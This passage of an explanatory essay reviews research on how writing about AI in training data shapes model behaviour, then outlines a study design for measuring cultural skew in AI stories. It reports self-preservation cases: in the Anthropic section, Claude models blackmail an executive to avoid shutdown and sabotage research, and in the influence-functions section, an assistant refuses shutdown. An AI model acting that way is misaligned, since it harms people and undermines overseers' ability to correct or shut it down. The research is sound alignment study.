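| Good examples at the end | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

### Good examples had the larger effect

Adding good examples throughout training cut the base model's misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent, and the improvement carried over to the held-out questions. Adding bad examples raised the figure only from 45 to 51 per cent and changed nothing on the held-out questions.

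The bad examples did carry over to held-out questions when the model read them at the very end of training, raising the rate of misaligned answers from 40 to 68 per cent. Recent text evidently affects a model more than text it read long before. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the model that read bad examples throughout became less misaligned early in the second stage of training, while it was still reading more of them. Tice and colleagues found no error in their setup that would explain this.

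Scores near 50 per cent, such as 45 and 51, are hard to interpret because a model that chose at random would score 50. A model that always picked the first option would also score 50 once the two orders were averaged, and the unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position. Part of its difference from the filtered model may therefore come from more erratic answers rather than a greater inclination to deceive. Scores of 9 and 74 per cent are too far from 50 for guessing or a position preference to explain them.

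The good examples seem to have taught the models something fairly narrow. The four models hardly differed on a standard personality questionnaire covering traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. The good examples also didn't protect models from the effects of later harmful training. When Tice and colleagues trained all four on subtly bad medical, financial or sports advice, each began to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. For example, one suggested car theft when asked how to make a quick buck.

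### How much survives post-training

Tice and colleagues tested whether behaviour learned from web text persists after the post-training that models go through before release. They gave all their models the same post-training, with more than two million sample conversations followed by over a quarter of a million pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model with good examples.

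The model that had read bad examples throughout did better than the unfiltered one, at 21 per cent. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour is easier to train out of it, as other researchers have found with toxic text. But the model that read bad examples at the end stayed at 43 per cent. Whether negative text about AI does lasting harm may therefore depend on when a model reads it, and in an ordinary corpus, stories about robots are spread throughout.

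Post-training also made the best base model do worse on the test, taking its result from 1 to 9 per cent. The safety data used in post-training mostly concerned toxic language and requests for dangerous information, whereas the test is about deception and the pursuit of power.

This post-training was much lighter than what leading companies use. OLMo 2, an open model of about the same size that was not trained on the synthetic documents, chose the misaligned action on only 8 per cent of the matched questions under the same instruction. The comparison is loose because OLMo 2's pretraining and post-training were both different, but it shows that a model can do well on this test without extra good examples. The test is also too easy for newer models. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99 per cent of the time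 when told to act as a misaligned AI would.

### What the filter took out

The study's closest test of whether stories about evil machines make models worse is its filtering experiment, because it removed text that was already on the web. But the filter removed far more than stories. It removed any document that contained one of about 220 terms, including "HAL 9000" and "Skynet" but also "OpenAI" and "large language models". It also removed documents that combined a word such as "robot" or "AI" with one of more than 300 others, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "goals".

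Technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among those that triggered the filter most often. One of the deleted documents reports on a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University about the ethics of military AI. Another is a podcast transcript that is mostly an advertisement for a free networking course, followed by a remark about humans being in "genocidal conflict" with any equally intelligent species. The list also included "transformer", the name of the design behind most language models, so the filter may have deleted pages about electrical transformers.

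Tice and colleagues deliberately used a broad filter to catch nearly all the negative portrayals of AI. As a result, nobody can tell which of the deleted texts accounted for the fall from 45 to 31 per cent. Removing safety essays is at least as likely to have caused it as removing novels, because the test questions paraphrase scenarios from such essays.

To check the filter, the researchers also labelled 529 documents by hand and found few in which an AI behaved well. This fits the common view that writing about AI is mostly gloomy, but the sample can't show how gloomy such writing is across the web. The researchers had chosen many of the documents because they mentioned science fiction or came from forums and collections about AI safety.

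In a smaller experiment, Tice and colleagues added each of two sets of stories to the second stage of training. For the first set, a model rewrote out-of-copyright books to include a kind AI. *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, gained a "happy and steadfast AI companion". The second set had 28,872 new stories about a virtuous being whose name was an invented symbol. Both sets reduced misaligned choices much less than the documents that matched the test.

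They offer several explanations. Much of the text in stories is about scenery, plot and other characters, and a small model may not be able to apply the example of a friendly companion on a raft to a question about designing its successor. The documents in the main experiment also resembled the test far more closely than the stories did. The result weakens the case against science fiction. If hundreds of millions of tokens of kind fictional AIs had little effect on a model of this size, it is not obvious that hostile ones have a large effect.

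### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Anthropic obtained better results with stories, using larger models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to fix a problem that the company had found in its Claude 4 models a year earlier. In the best-known test, an AI that handles a fictional company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and researchers record whether it threatens to expose him. The AI resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of scenarios, according to The Indian Express (*Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*).

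Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for such behaviour: Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other skills might have carried over badly, or the safety training might have left a gap. They favour the last explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, so it had learned little about how to behave when it could send emails by itself. They argue that in such a situation the model falls back on its pretraining prior, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acting as an AI in that story would be likely to act.

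They reject the first two explanations partly because further reinforcement learning improved the models' behaviour, even in a model trained on no special documents. But that reinforcement learning used only tasks meant to make a model harmless, so the improvement doesn't rule out that training for other skills contributed to the blackmail.

In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a different name detaches the model from the character that post-training had made safe. This reading is reasonable and fits Marks and colleagues' view that the assistant is one character among many. But it doesn't show where the other characters learned to misbehave, and the model still misbehaved quite often when it was called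 Claude.

### Stories about well-behaved machines

If the pretraining prior is the problem, changing it should help even when post-training stays the same. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by further training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, roughly a hundred novels' worth. They then gave it a small amount of ordinary conversation training and compared it with a model trained without the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less often in tests like the one about blackmail.

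A base model wrote the stories. Its prompt contained Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to think and behave. The prompt then introduced a story about a superintelligent AI, supposedly written by Claude in the same spirit. The stories were openly fictional and were not specifically about blackmail. The models in these experiments had also finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so they could not have read about it.

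The effect grew when training also included imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution or showed AIs following it. With a large set of these documents and an emphasis on positive stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate comparison that isolated the effect of the stories, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 of them to the other documents, and rates of blackmail and similar misbehaviour fell by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3.

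Many of those stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. They showed an AI setting "healthy boundaries", coping with self-criticism and staying calm, often with an inner monologue. Kutasov and colleagues think this emphasis on mental health matters, but admit that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

Other kinds of training also reduced misbehaviour, and some were more efficient than training on text about AIs. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a temptation much like those in three tests of misbehaviour. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour across the tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

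The best results for the amount of text came from conversations in which a human user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations, which contain no hostile or heroic machines, brought the rate down to about 1 per cent. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 19 per cent above because the tests and starting points were different.

### From "most likely" to a headline

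Anthropic found that documents about well-behaved AIs made its models behave better, but it only conjectures that science fiction had made them behave badly. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction. On X, the company blamed a wider category, "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Press reports were less cautious. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) states that the company "has traced" the behaviour to science fiction, and Ars Technica soon followed with the headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

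None of the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* removed science fiction from the training data or added more of the frightening kind. Training on stories about well-behaved AI could have reduced blackmail whatever its cause, so the reduction doesn't show that the model learned to blackmail from science fiction.

The forum post *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* makes a similar objection. It argues that the research Anthropic cites is only vaguely related to hyperstition, which here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it into existence.

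That goes a little too far. The experiments support a weaker claim, that documents a model reads before post-training affect how it behaves afterwards. They don't show which documents taught Claude to blackmail, and those documents may not have been about AI at all. Novels, court reports and news stories describe plenty of people who use an affair as leverage, and a model could act like the employee who is about to lose his job. The scenario also suggests blackmail, because a reader who finds a threat of shutdown and a secret affair in the same inbox expects the two to be connected.

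Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on stories about well-behaved AIs with models trained on no extra stories. They did not include a control group trained on stories about honest humans, which would have shown whether it matters that the hero is a machine. Tracing a model's answers back to particular training passages would identify their source more directly.

*Alignment Pretraining* fills part of this gap, since its model behaved better when most text about AI was filtered out of its training data. The paper also shows that adding text about misbehaving AIs late in training can make a model behave worse. These findings and Anthropic's results make it likely that writing about AI influences how models act, but how much of that influence comes from fiction is unknown.

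### Imitation or reasoning

A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article rejects the idea that AI learns bad behaviour from human literature. The writer thinks fictional AIs resist shutdown for the same reason a real one would, because a system that keeps running can more easily achieve almost any goal. Researchers call this kind of intermediate aim an instrumental goal. If the writer is right, removing the stories would change little, because a capable AI would work out the strategy by itself.

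Some of Claude's output fits this account. In one run of the blackmail test, the model wrote that its goal was to serve American interests, that shutdown would end its ability to do so, and that threatening the executive was therefore the most effective approach. It did not describe itself as evil or as a rebel against humanity.

The output fits imitation equally well, because many fictional machines give the same reasons. The filtering result somewhat favours imitation, because the filtered and unfiltered models chose the misaligned action at different rates even though they faced identical situations, in which it had the same advantages. But these were small models picking between two written options. A much more capable model might work out the instrumental argument without learning it from its training data, so this evidence against the writer's view may not apply to the systems that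 worry the writer most.

### Blame, and whether to stop writing

Other critics object to what the explanation implies about responsibility. Futurism's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* accuses the company of blaming humanity's collective output for a problem that the company exists to solve. In its statement on X, Anthropic does trace the behaviour to a source outside the company, but it also says that its post-training "wasn't making it better". Kutasov and colleagues spend most of their article on the failings of their own training data. Developers choose their training data, so even if stories were the source, Anthropic was responsible for training on them without a remedy.

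The experiments give novelists and safety researchers little reason to cut back on gloomy writing about AI. With good examples already in the corpus, filtering out other text about AI lowered the base model's misaligned choices only from 9 to 4 per cent. After post-training, the filtered and unfiltered versions differed by 2 percentage points when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Tice and colleagues conclude that adding good examples is easier and more effective than removing bad ones.

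Filtering also has drawbacks. A model that has never read about deceptive AI may not recognise deception, and the filter would delete warnings along with the stories. Transformer's article points out that it would itself have to be removed.

The article also describes a compromise called conditional pretraining. Developers would keep the dark stories but label them as bad, and train the model not to act on them. A filter has to catch about 90 per cent of the relevant text to work, but a model trained on labelled examples may recognise similar stories that nobody labelled. Neither study tested this method.

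### Who writes the better stories

In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) compares the corrective stories to children's literature. He says people have fed models their worst fears about machines, as if parents told toddlers mainly about humanity's bad decisions. He calls the material that feeds an imagination its "imagination diet" and supports Anthropic's attempt to improve Claude's.

Different parents choose different books for their children, and those books carry different values, as Rettberg's example of Cardamom Town showed. But the corrective stories for Claude all follow one company's constitution, even though the resulting model answers people in many countries.

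Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like other training methods, would work just as well for someone with bad values. They treat the choice of an AI's values as important but outside the scope of their study. Their test still reflects such a choice, because it has to label one action in each pair as aligned. In the question about the successor, the aligned AI follows its developers' specification even if that means its own preferences disappear. In another question, it declines to make itself less responsive to its operators.

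The test is built on the opposition between obedience and revolt that critics find in Western robot stories, and the good examples train the model to choose obedience. Most people would probably approve of obedience in a powerful and poorly understood machine, but Archer Pechawis, the Cree contributor to *Making Kin with the Machines*, feared obedient AIs more than rebellious ones. Thousands of documents praising an AI for deferring to its developer would not reassure him. An AI that refuses its owner's orders because they would harm someone else, as a relative might, fits neither answer to the question about the successor.

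The public may disagree about the ideal AI as well. In the survey by Ge and colleagues, a much larger share of Chinese than European American participants wanted AI to have autonomy. Writers in Beijing and Boston might therefore portray a good machine differently. The AI in Anthropic's stories complicates this contrast because it has boundaries and an inner life, which few people would expect of a mere servant. But these qualities come from a particular idea of mental health, and Kutasov and colleagues do not discuss whether that idea suits readers everywhere.

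Language models also wrote nearly all of this material, so it may share the habits of other generated fiction. In its instructions for generating synthetic documents, Anthropic told the model never to use the names Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah or Emily, which suggests that its researchers had noticed models overusing them. Anthropic also asked for many types of document, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI. Varying names and formats does not guarantee varied plots or values, as the stories for 236 countries showed.

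### The missing comparison

Neither study varied the cultural origin of the text. Tice and colleagues trained models on English text and varied how much of it was about AI, or whether the AI in it behaved well or badly. The fictional AIs they mention as filter terms are HAL 9000, Skynet and GLaDOS, the murderous computer in the American video game *Portal*. The filter would have removed a story about a Japanese or Indian robot only if it contained other words on the list. Their stories about the being with an invented symbol for a name were set in various places and periods, but all of them went into a single training set.

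The results are therefore compatible with two different views about culture. Western stories might have a special influence because they so often end in a struggle for control. Or any text in which an AI deceives someone might have the same effect, wherever its author lives. In that case, the origin of a corpus would matter only if some traditions contain more such text than others, which no one has properly counted.

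## How the skew could be measured

Researchers would have to collect stories from models and from people in several cultures, under the same conditions, to count how often machines rebel in a tradition's stories or in the ones a model writes by default. No published study seems to have done this, although most of what such a study would need already exists.

### Prompts, models and writers

Three open requests, none of which mentions a country, a love affair or a mood, would be enough to measure the skew. "Write a story" shows whether a model includes AI without being asked. "Write a story set a hundred years from now" shows whether it associates the future with AI. "Write a story about an artificial intelligence" shows which machine, place and ending it picks when given only the subject.

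Teams in each country should write their own prompts from a shared brief, for example in English, Hindi, Japanese, Polish and Swahili. A translated prompt can carry over English assumptions, such as a technical term for AI that local storytellers would rarely use. But the teams will also word their prompts differently, so each team should translate a few of the others' prompts. If a prompt written in Japanese and one translated into Japanese from Polish lead to the same endings, the wording probably matters little. Some of the English prompts should come from Nigeria and India, to separate the effect of the English language from that of American culture.

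Changing the language of a prompt may not remove a Western default. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) cites research in which outputs aligned most with Western regions when prompts named no culture, and other research that found a Western bias even when prompts were in non-Western languages.

The models should come from several countries and include both base models and the assistants that developers made from them. Meta, Alibaba and the French company Mistral have all released such pairs. OLMo 3 is especially useful because its training data is public. Every model should continue the same story openings, since base models follow instructions poorly. The assistants should also answer the requests. Each story needs a new session so that a model can't carry characters over from the previous one.

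People in each country would write to the same prompts. Russell and colleagues derived their prompts from finished stories, so their human writers never saw the prompts. Recent stories from the web would be hard to use instead. Brei and colleagues used only Reddit stories from the past year, because the models were unlikely to have trained on them, but then had to check that no model had written them. Supervised writing sessions would produce stories that models had neither trained on nor written, though the writers would be less comfortable and might write less well.

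### What the coders record

Coders are readers who answer the same questions about every story. The table applies six questions to two stories described earlier, Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* and Xia Jia's *Tongtong's Summer*.

| Question | *With Folded Hands* | *Tongtong's Summer* |
|---|---|---|
| Where does it take place? | An American town | A Chinese family's home |
| What names do the characters have? | English surnames | Chinese names |
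| What is the AI's role? | Servant and guardian | Carer, with a person operating it |
| How does it relate to people? | It obeys a directive and controls them | It helps them look after each other |
| How does the story end? | People are safe and have nothing to do | Old people are more useful and less lonely |
| Does the plot turn on an opposition? | Yes, ease against uselessness | No |

Classifying even these two stories requires guidelines. The robot in *Tongtong's Summer* has a human operator, so the guidelines must cover whether it counts as an AI. They must also include "no identifiable place" as an answer, because most of the stories GPT-4 wrote for Beguš are set in invented cities.

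The last question needs the strictest definition, since a determined reader can find an opposition in almost any plot. A plot could count as built around an opposition if it meets three conditions: the coder can name two outcomes or positions, the story treats them as incompatible, and the story ends with one of them winning or with something between them. Coders would write down the two terms in their own words before seeing any list, and other people would group the answers later. Because the coders wouldn't start from the four pairs of hopes and fears that Cave and Dihal proposed, those pairs might not appear in the results.

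Ideally, the coders grew up in the culture whose stories they read. For *TALES* (2025), a study of how models misrepresent Indian cultures, 108 native residents of 71 regions read generated stories, using guidelines that defined each term and gave one or two examples. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) describes a way to compare readers. The researchers removed all information about the stories' authors, then had a group in India and a group in Nigeria separately judge every set of stories.

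Removing the author's name may not be enough to hide the source, because a coder who sees a character name that models often use, such as Dr Elara Voss, will suspect that a model wrote the story. Coders could therefore guess after each story whether a person or a model wrote it. If they found more oppositions in the stories they attributed to models, regardless of who actually wrote them, their expectations would be affecting the results.

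### How far two coders agree

Suppose that two coders read 100 stories, and each finds an opposition in 70 of them. They give the same answer for 80 stories. That sounds good, but two people who said yes at random 70 per cent of the time would agree on 58 stories (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

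Agreement corrected for chance is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42 here, or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Brei and colleagues' expert readers reached 0.56 on their eight pairs of character traits, which counts as moderate agreement. So a question about oppositions could easily be no more reliable, even with trained readers. A pilot on a few dozen stories would show which definitions need rewriting.

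The language of the stories matters too. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), two readers per country rated stories for cultural relevance, fluency and coherence. Their ratings correlated at 0.7 to 0.9 for stories in Indonesian, Chinese or Arabic. For English stories about Indonesia and Egypt, some of the correlations for fluency and coherence fell to 0.2 or zero. Two readers per country is a very small sample, but the result is a reason to code stories in the language of the prompt rather than in English translation.

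Coders from different cultures can disagree without either being wrong. *JuICE* (2026), a collection of 7,470 cultural and linguistic mistakes in AI-written texts for four countries, includes a story set in Indonesia that uses the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell. Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. A coder in Boston and one in Jakarta could disagree about the mood of that scene and each be right about how readers at home would take it. They might also disagree about a robot's refusal, with one seeing a revolt and the other a family quarrel. The study should therefore report agreement within each culture separately from agreement between cultures.

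### Total variation distance

Once coders have sorted the stories, total variation distance gives the skew as one number. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares in the outputs (p) and the shares in the reference (q):

TV = ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … )

The distance is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. In the following invented example, coders have assigned each AI story to a cultural tradition based on its setting, characters and references.

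| Tradition | Model's stories (%) | Published fiction (%) | Difference | World population (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglophone | 70 | 40 | 30 | 6 | 64 |
| Other European | 15 | 20 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| East Asian | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Other | 5 | 10 | 5 | 66 | 61 |
| Half the sum | | | 30 | | 71 |

The model scores 0.30 against published fiction and 0.71 against population, which means that 30 of every 100 stories would have to come from a different tradition to match the fiction, and 71 to match the population. The total is halved because each misplaced story is counted twice, once in the tradition that has too many stories and once in the tradition that has too few.

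The two references differ by 0.56, so a model that reproduced the fiction market perfectly would still score 0.56 against population. Most of this model's 0.71 therefore reflects who publishes science fiction rather than skew the model adds.

The score doesn't show the direction of the skew, so a report needs the table as well. The score also depends on the categories. It would be the same whether the five "other" stories all took place in Brazil or were spread over Africa, South Asia and Latin America. Splitting a category can raise the distance but never lower it, so scores are comparable only when they use the same categories.

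### Which reference for which purpose

World population is a suitable baseline for where stories are set when they are meant for readers everywhere, but a poor one for stories in a single language. Someone who asks for stories in Japanese wouldn't expect two thirds of them to take place in Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

Comparing a model's output with published fiction shows whether the model distorts the genre, but researchers must first decide what to count. Counting titles gives a self-published novel with ten readers as much weight as *Dune*, while counting copies sold favours countries with large book markets and good sales records. Both methods may miss stories that circulate on Chinese web platforms or in Nigerian magazines.

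To test whether a model exaggerates the patterns in its training text, researchers have to compare its depictions of AI with the AI fiction in that text. This is impossible for most commercial models because the companies keep their data private. For OLMo 3, researchers could search the corpus for stories about AI and have the same coders read a random sample.

For most of the questions about plots, the best reference is stories that people in the same country wrote to the same prompt. Nobody knows what share of the world's AI stories "should" end in revolt, and nobody can calculate it from population figures. Comparing a model's stories with local writers' stories at least shows whether a Hindi-speaking user gets endings that Hindi-speaking writers would choose. However, a few hundred volunteers may not write like a country's novelists.

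The choice of reference can move a score from 0.30 to 0.71, so researchers should publish their references before they generate any stories. Otherwise, once the results are out, a critic of AI companies can pick population as the reference and a company can pick published fiction.

### How many stories

A share from a sample carries an error that depends on the number of stories, n. The usual 95 per cent margin is

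1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 70 of 100 stories are Anglophone, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 9 percentage points, so the model's long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 79 per cent. With 50 stories, the number per country in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, the margin is about 13 points, and with 1,000 it is about 3. The margin is wider when comparing two models because both shares are uncertain. If the shares are 70 and 60 per cent, with 100 stories from each model, the margin on the difference is about 13 points, so the models may not differ at all.

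Small samples also inflate the distance. A model whose true shares exactly matched the invented fiction reference would still average a distance of about 0.07 with 100 stories and about 0.02 with 1,000, because chance pushes some measured shares above the reference and others below it.

These formulas assume that the stories are independent, but stories that share a prompt tend to resemble each other. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of stories by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of stories per prompt and ρ (rho) is the correlation between stories from the same prompt. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand stories from ten prompts give as much information as about 92 independent stories, while a thousand from a hundred prompts give as much as about 526. Writing many prompts is therefore better than running a few prompts hundreds of times.

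### Letting a model do the coding

Four models, each in a base and an assistant version, could write four stories for each of 100 prompts in each of five languages, for a total of 16,000 stories. Generating them would be cheap, as Russell and colleagues produced 51,336 stories and coded their features for about $4,400. Having people code the stories would cost much more. If two people each spent 15 minutes on every story, the coding would take 8,000 hours and cost $156,000 at the $19.50 an hour that annotators earned for *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*.

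An obvious shortcut is to have another language model answer the coders' questions, which can work well when the questions are concrete. Russell and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Flash with human readers on 240 answers and got an average kappa of 0.84. Across five repeated runs, the model's answers agreed with each other at 0.90 on a similar scale. The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every run.

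Cultural questions are harder. For *JuICE*, native speakers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked mistakes in stories, advice and creative ideas. Ten models then tried to find the same mistakes. The best had an F1 score of 0.51, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a model's objections that were valid with the share of real mistakes it found. No model found more than 48 per cent of the mistakes people had marked. The models did better on plain factual errors than on details such as a coffee shop in Bangladesh where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Giving them definitions and examples of each type of mistake helped.

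A judge that shares the skew under study can also hide it. Suppose a model judge treats an American suburb as having no particular culture, and so labels half of the 70 Anglophone stories in the invented example "no identifiable tradition". If the researchers leave those stories out, the measured Anglophone share falls from 70 to 54 per cent and the measured distance from published fiction falls from 0.30 to 0.17.

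Excluding the judge from the models under test prevents it from favouring its own answers but doesn't solve this problem. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash rated 1,238 answers by seven other models and gave higher scores than the human annotator on every measure. Using a single judge is still common practice, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 multilingual studies. Using several is better, but judges trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. *Jury Duty* (2026) offers a better check, though for images, by comparing judges associated with different cultures with human raters from those cultures.

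A sensible compromise is for a model to code every story and for people to code a random tenth in each language. The difference between their results on that tenth is then used to correct the model's overall estimate. Suppose the model finds an opposition in 40 per cent of all the stories. If it finds one in 42 per cent of the shared tenth and people find one in 50 per cent, the model's estimate is raised by 8 points, to 48 per cent. This correction has a sampling error. For questions on which the model does badly, people should probably code every story.

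### Estimating the influence of a passage

Influence functions, a method from statistics, can partly explain why a model writes the stories it does, which even a perfect count could not do. Without retraining the model, they estimate how its output would change if its developers had added one more passage to the training data.

The calculation compares two directions. The first, g(a), is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make a given answer more probable. The second, g(z), is the direction in which they move when the model learns a given passage. The influence of the passage on the answer is then roughly

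g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The matrix H describes how sharply the model's errors on its training text increase as the parameters move in each direction. The inverse of H gives more weight to directions in which the errors increase less. A large positive result means that training on the passage makes the answer more likely. H is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

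Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one example, a user tells an assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant says it does not, because it enjoys living and learning. For the largest model, the most influential passage they found came from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010*, in which the computer Hal says it enjoys working with people and asks why the crew can't stay. Most of the other top passages were also science fiction about AIs that behave like living beings, but one was about a man dying of thirst in a desert and another was about chronic illness.

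For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages had only words such as "continue" and "existing" in common with the answer. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. A study of small models could therefore miss the kind of influence that matters most here.

This is the most direct evidence so far that science fiction contributes to how an assistant describes itself, but it is limited. For an early assistant's answers that included a plan to make as many paperclips as possible or a stated wish to become superintelligent, nearly all the most influential passages were articles about the dangers of AI, not fiction. Grosse and colleagues could search only part of the corpus, and they calculated influences on the pretrained model, although the answers came from a later, post-trained version. The results therefore don't show what post-training contributed.

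Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the passages that influence functions rank highest have the property that matters. They trained one small model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. For cases that only the first model got right, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. For one grammatical construction, up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property. The best figure was 30 per cent for another construction and 35 per cent for facts. Many of the remaining sentences were loosely relevant. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, most of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two places.

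A search for the source of a robot revolt in a generated story might likewise return passages that contain robots but no revolt. Sindlinger and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing pairs of sentences that differed in one respect. Researchers could do the same with stories by giving one generated story two endings, a revolt and a reconciliation, and ranking passages by how much more they favour the revolt.

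Researchers could then label the top passages by origin and check whether Anglophone fiction appears among them more often than its share of the corpus would predict. They would need a rule for assigning origin, since Clarke was British and wrote *2010* in Sri Lanka. The result would estimate which passages make an ending more likely, but it would not show the effect of removing a whole tradition. If a model can learn the same plot from a thousand novels, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each can have a small score. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness and checks its results by training 270 small models with different groups of text removed.

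### Matching text word for word

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, is quicker and much simpler. It looks for strings of words in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. It first finds the longest matches, then keeps those made up of the rarest words, and shows up to ten source documents for each (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). For the largest OLMo model it supported in 2025, it searched 3.2 billion documents in about four and a half seconds.

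In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the search matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" from a Tolkien-style story to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Unlike Grosse and colleagues' calculation, the search also covers post-training data, so it could show whether a stock phrase about machines appears in the web text, the sample conversations, or both.

A match proves that the words were in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn that it doesn't prove the matching document caused the output, and a common phrase may have thousands of sources. The lack of a match proves even less, because a model can reuse a plot in new words. Grosse and colleagues found no near-copies of the shutdown answer in the text they searched, so word matching would probably have missed the connection with Hal.

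Changing the names in a text may be enough to stop OLMoTrace from finding its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that, in a test on program code, replacing variable names broke the matches into short pieces that many documents shared. Beyond about 15 tokens, OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source reliably. Fiction may behave differently, but replacing Victor with Elara throughout a story poses the same difficulty. The tool is therefore best for tracing names, titles and set phrases, and of little use for tracing endings.

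### Changing only the origin of the stories

The strongest evidence would come from training several models that differ only in where the fiction about AI in their training data comes from. Such an experiment could follow the design of Tice and colleagues, whose models shared nearly everything except the text about AI.

The experiment has to separate the effect of a story's origin from that of its plot. One way is to train a model on each of four collections of equal size: Anglophone stories that end in revolt, Anglophone stories that end in coexistence, and Japanese stories with each ending. Another model would train on no extra stories. If the two revolt collections had the same effect on what a model writes, the effect would come from the plot rather than the origin. If their effects differed, something else about the tradition would have to be responsible, such as what the machines want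 or whether they belong to a family. Two further collections, each with its tradition's natural mix of endings, would show the combined effect of origin and plot.

Keeping everything else equal is difficult. If the Japanese stories stay in Japanese, the collections differ in language as well as in origin. If they are translated into English, they will lose some of what makes them Japanese. It may be best to run both versions and see whether the results agree.

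The supply of stories is a practical limit. In their main experiment, Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens of documents to the pretraining text, equal to about 36,000 novels and surely more than writers in any tradition have produced about AI. Language models could write the missing stories, but every collection would then reflect the models' own tendencies. A smaller amount may be enough, since Anthropic changed its models' behaviour with about a hundred novels' worth of stories. Collecting that much human-written fiction is realistic if the copyright holders agree.

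Computing time is another limit. One full run took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Since late additions worked well in their experiment, it might be enough to repeat only the last tenth of training, which would take roughly 2,000 hours. Seven versions with three repetitions each would then need about 42,000 hours, or little more than two full runs. But text added late affects the model more, so this shortcut would probably exaggerate the effect of stories scattered through an ordinary corpus.

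Fine-tuning a finished assistant would take even less compute. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained an assistant to respond to story requests with generated stories about two people, John and Alex. Alex is helpful until John tells him not to do something, then starts talking about bees. Such an odd habit is easy to recognise later. A study of culture could similarly give the machines in each collection a different harmless quirk, so that a quirk in a new story would show which collection the model was drawing on. This should be a side experiment, because adding the quirks would slightly alter the original stories.

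After training, all the models would answer the open prompts, and the blind coders would read the answers. The prompts should cover different subjects from the added stories, so that a model can't succeed by repeating those stories. If the stories are mostly about spaceships, for example, a prompt could ask about a hospital. The developers would then give all the models the same post-training and repeat the test.

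A clear difference between the versions would show that the origin of AI fiction can change how a model of that size depicts AI when it is trained on that amount of such fiction. Counts, influence scores and text matches can't show this. But the difference wouldn't tell us how much of the skew in a commercial assistant comes from its pretraining text, because that also depends on how much AI fiction the company used and on everything it did to the model after pretraining.
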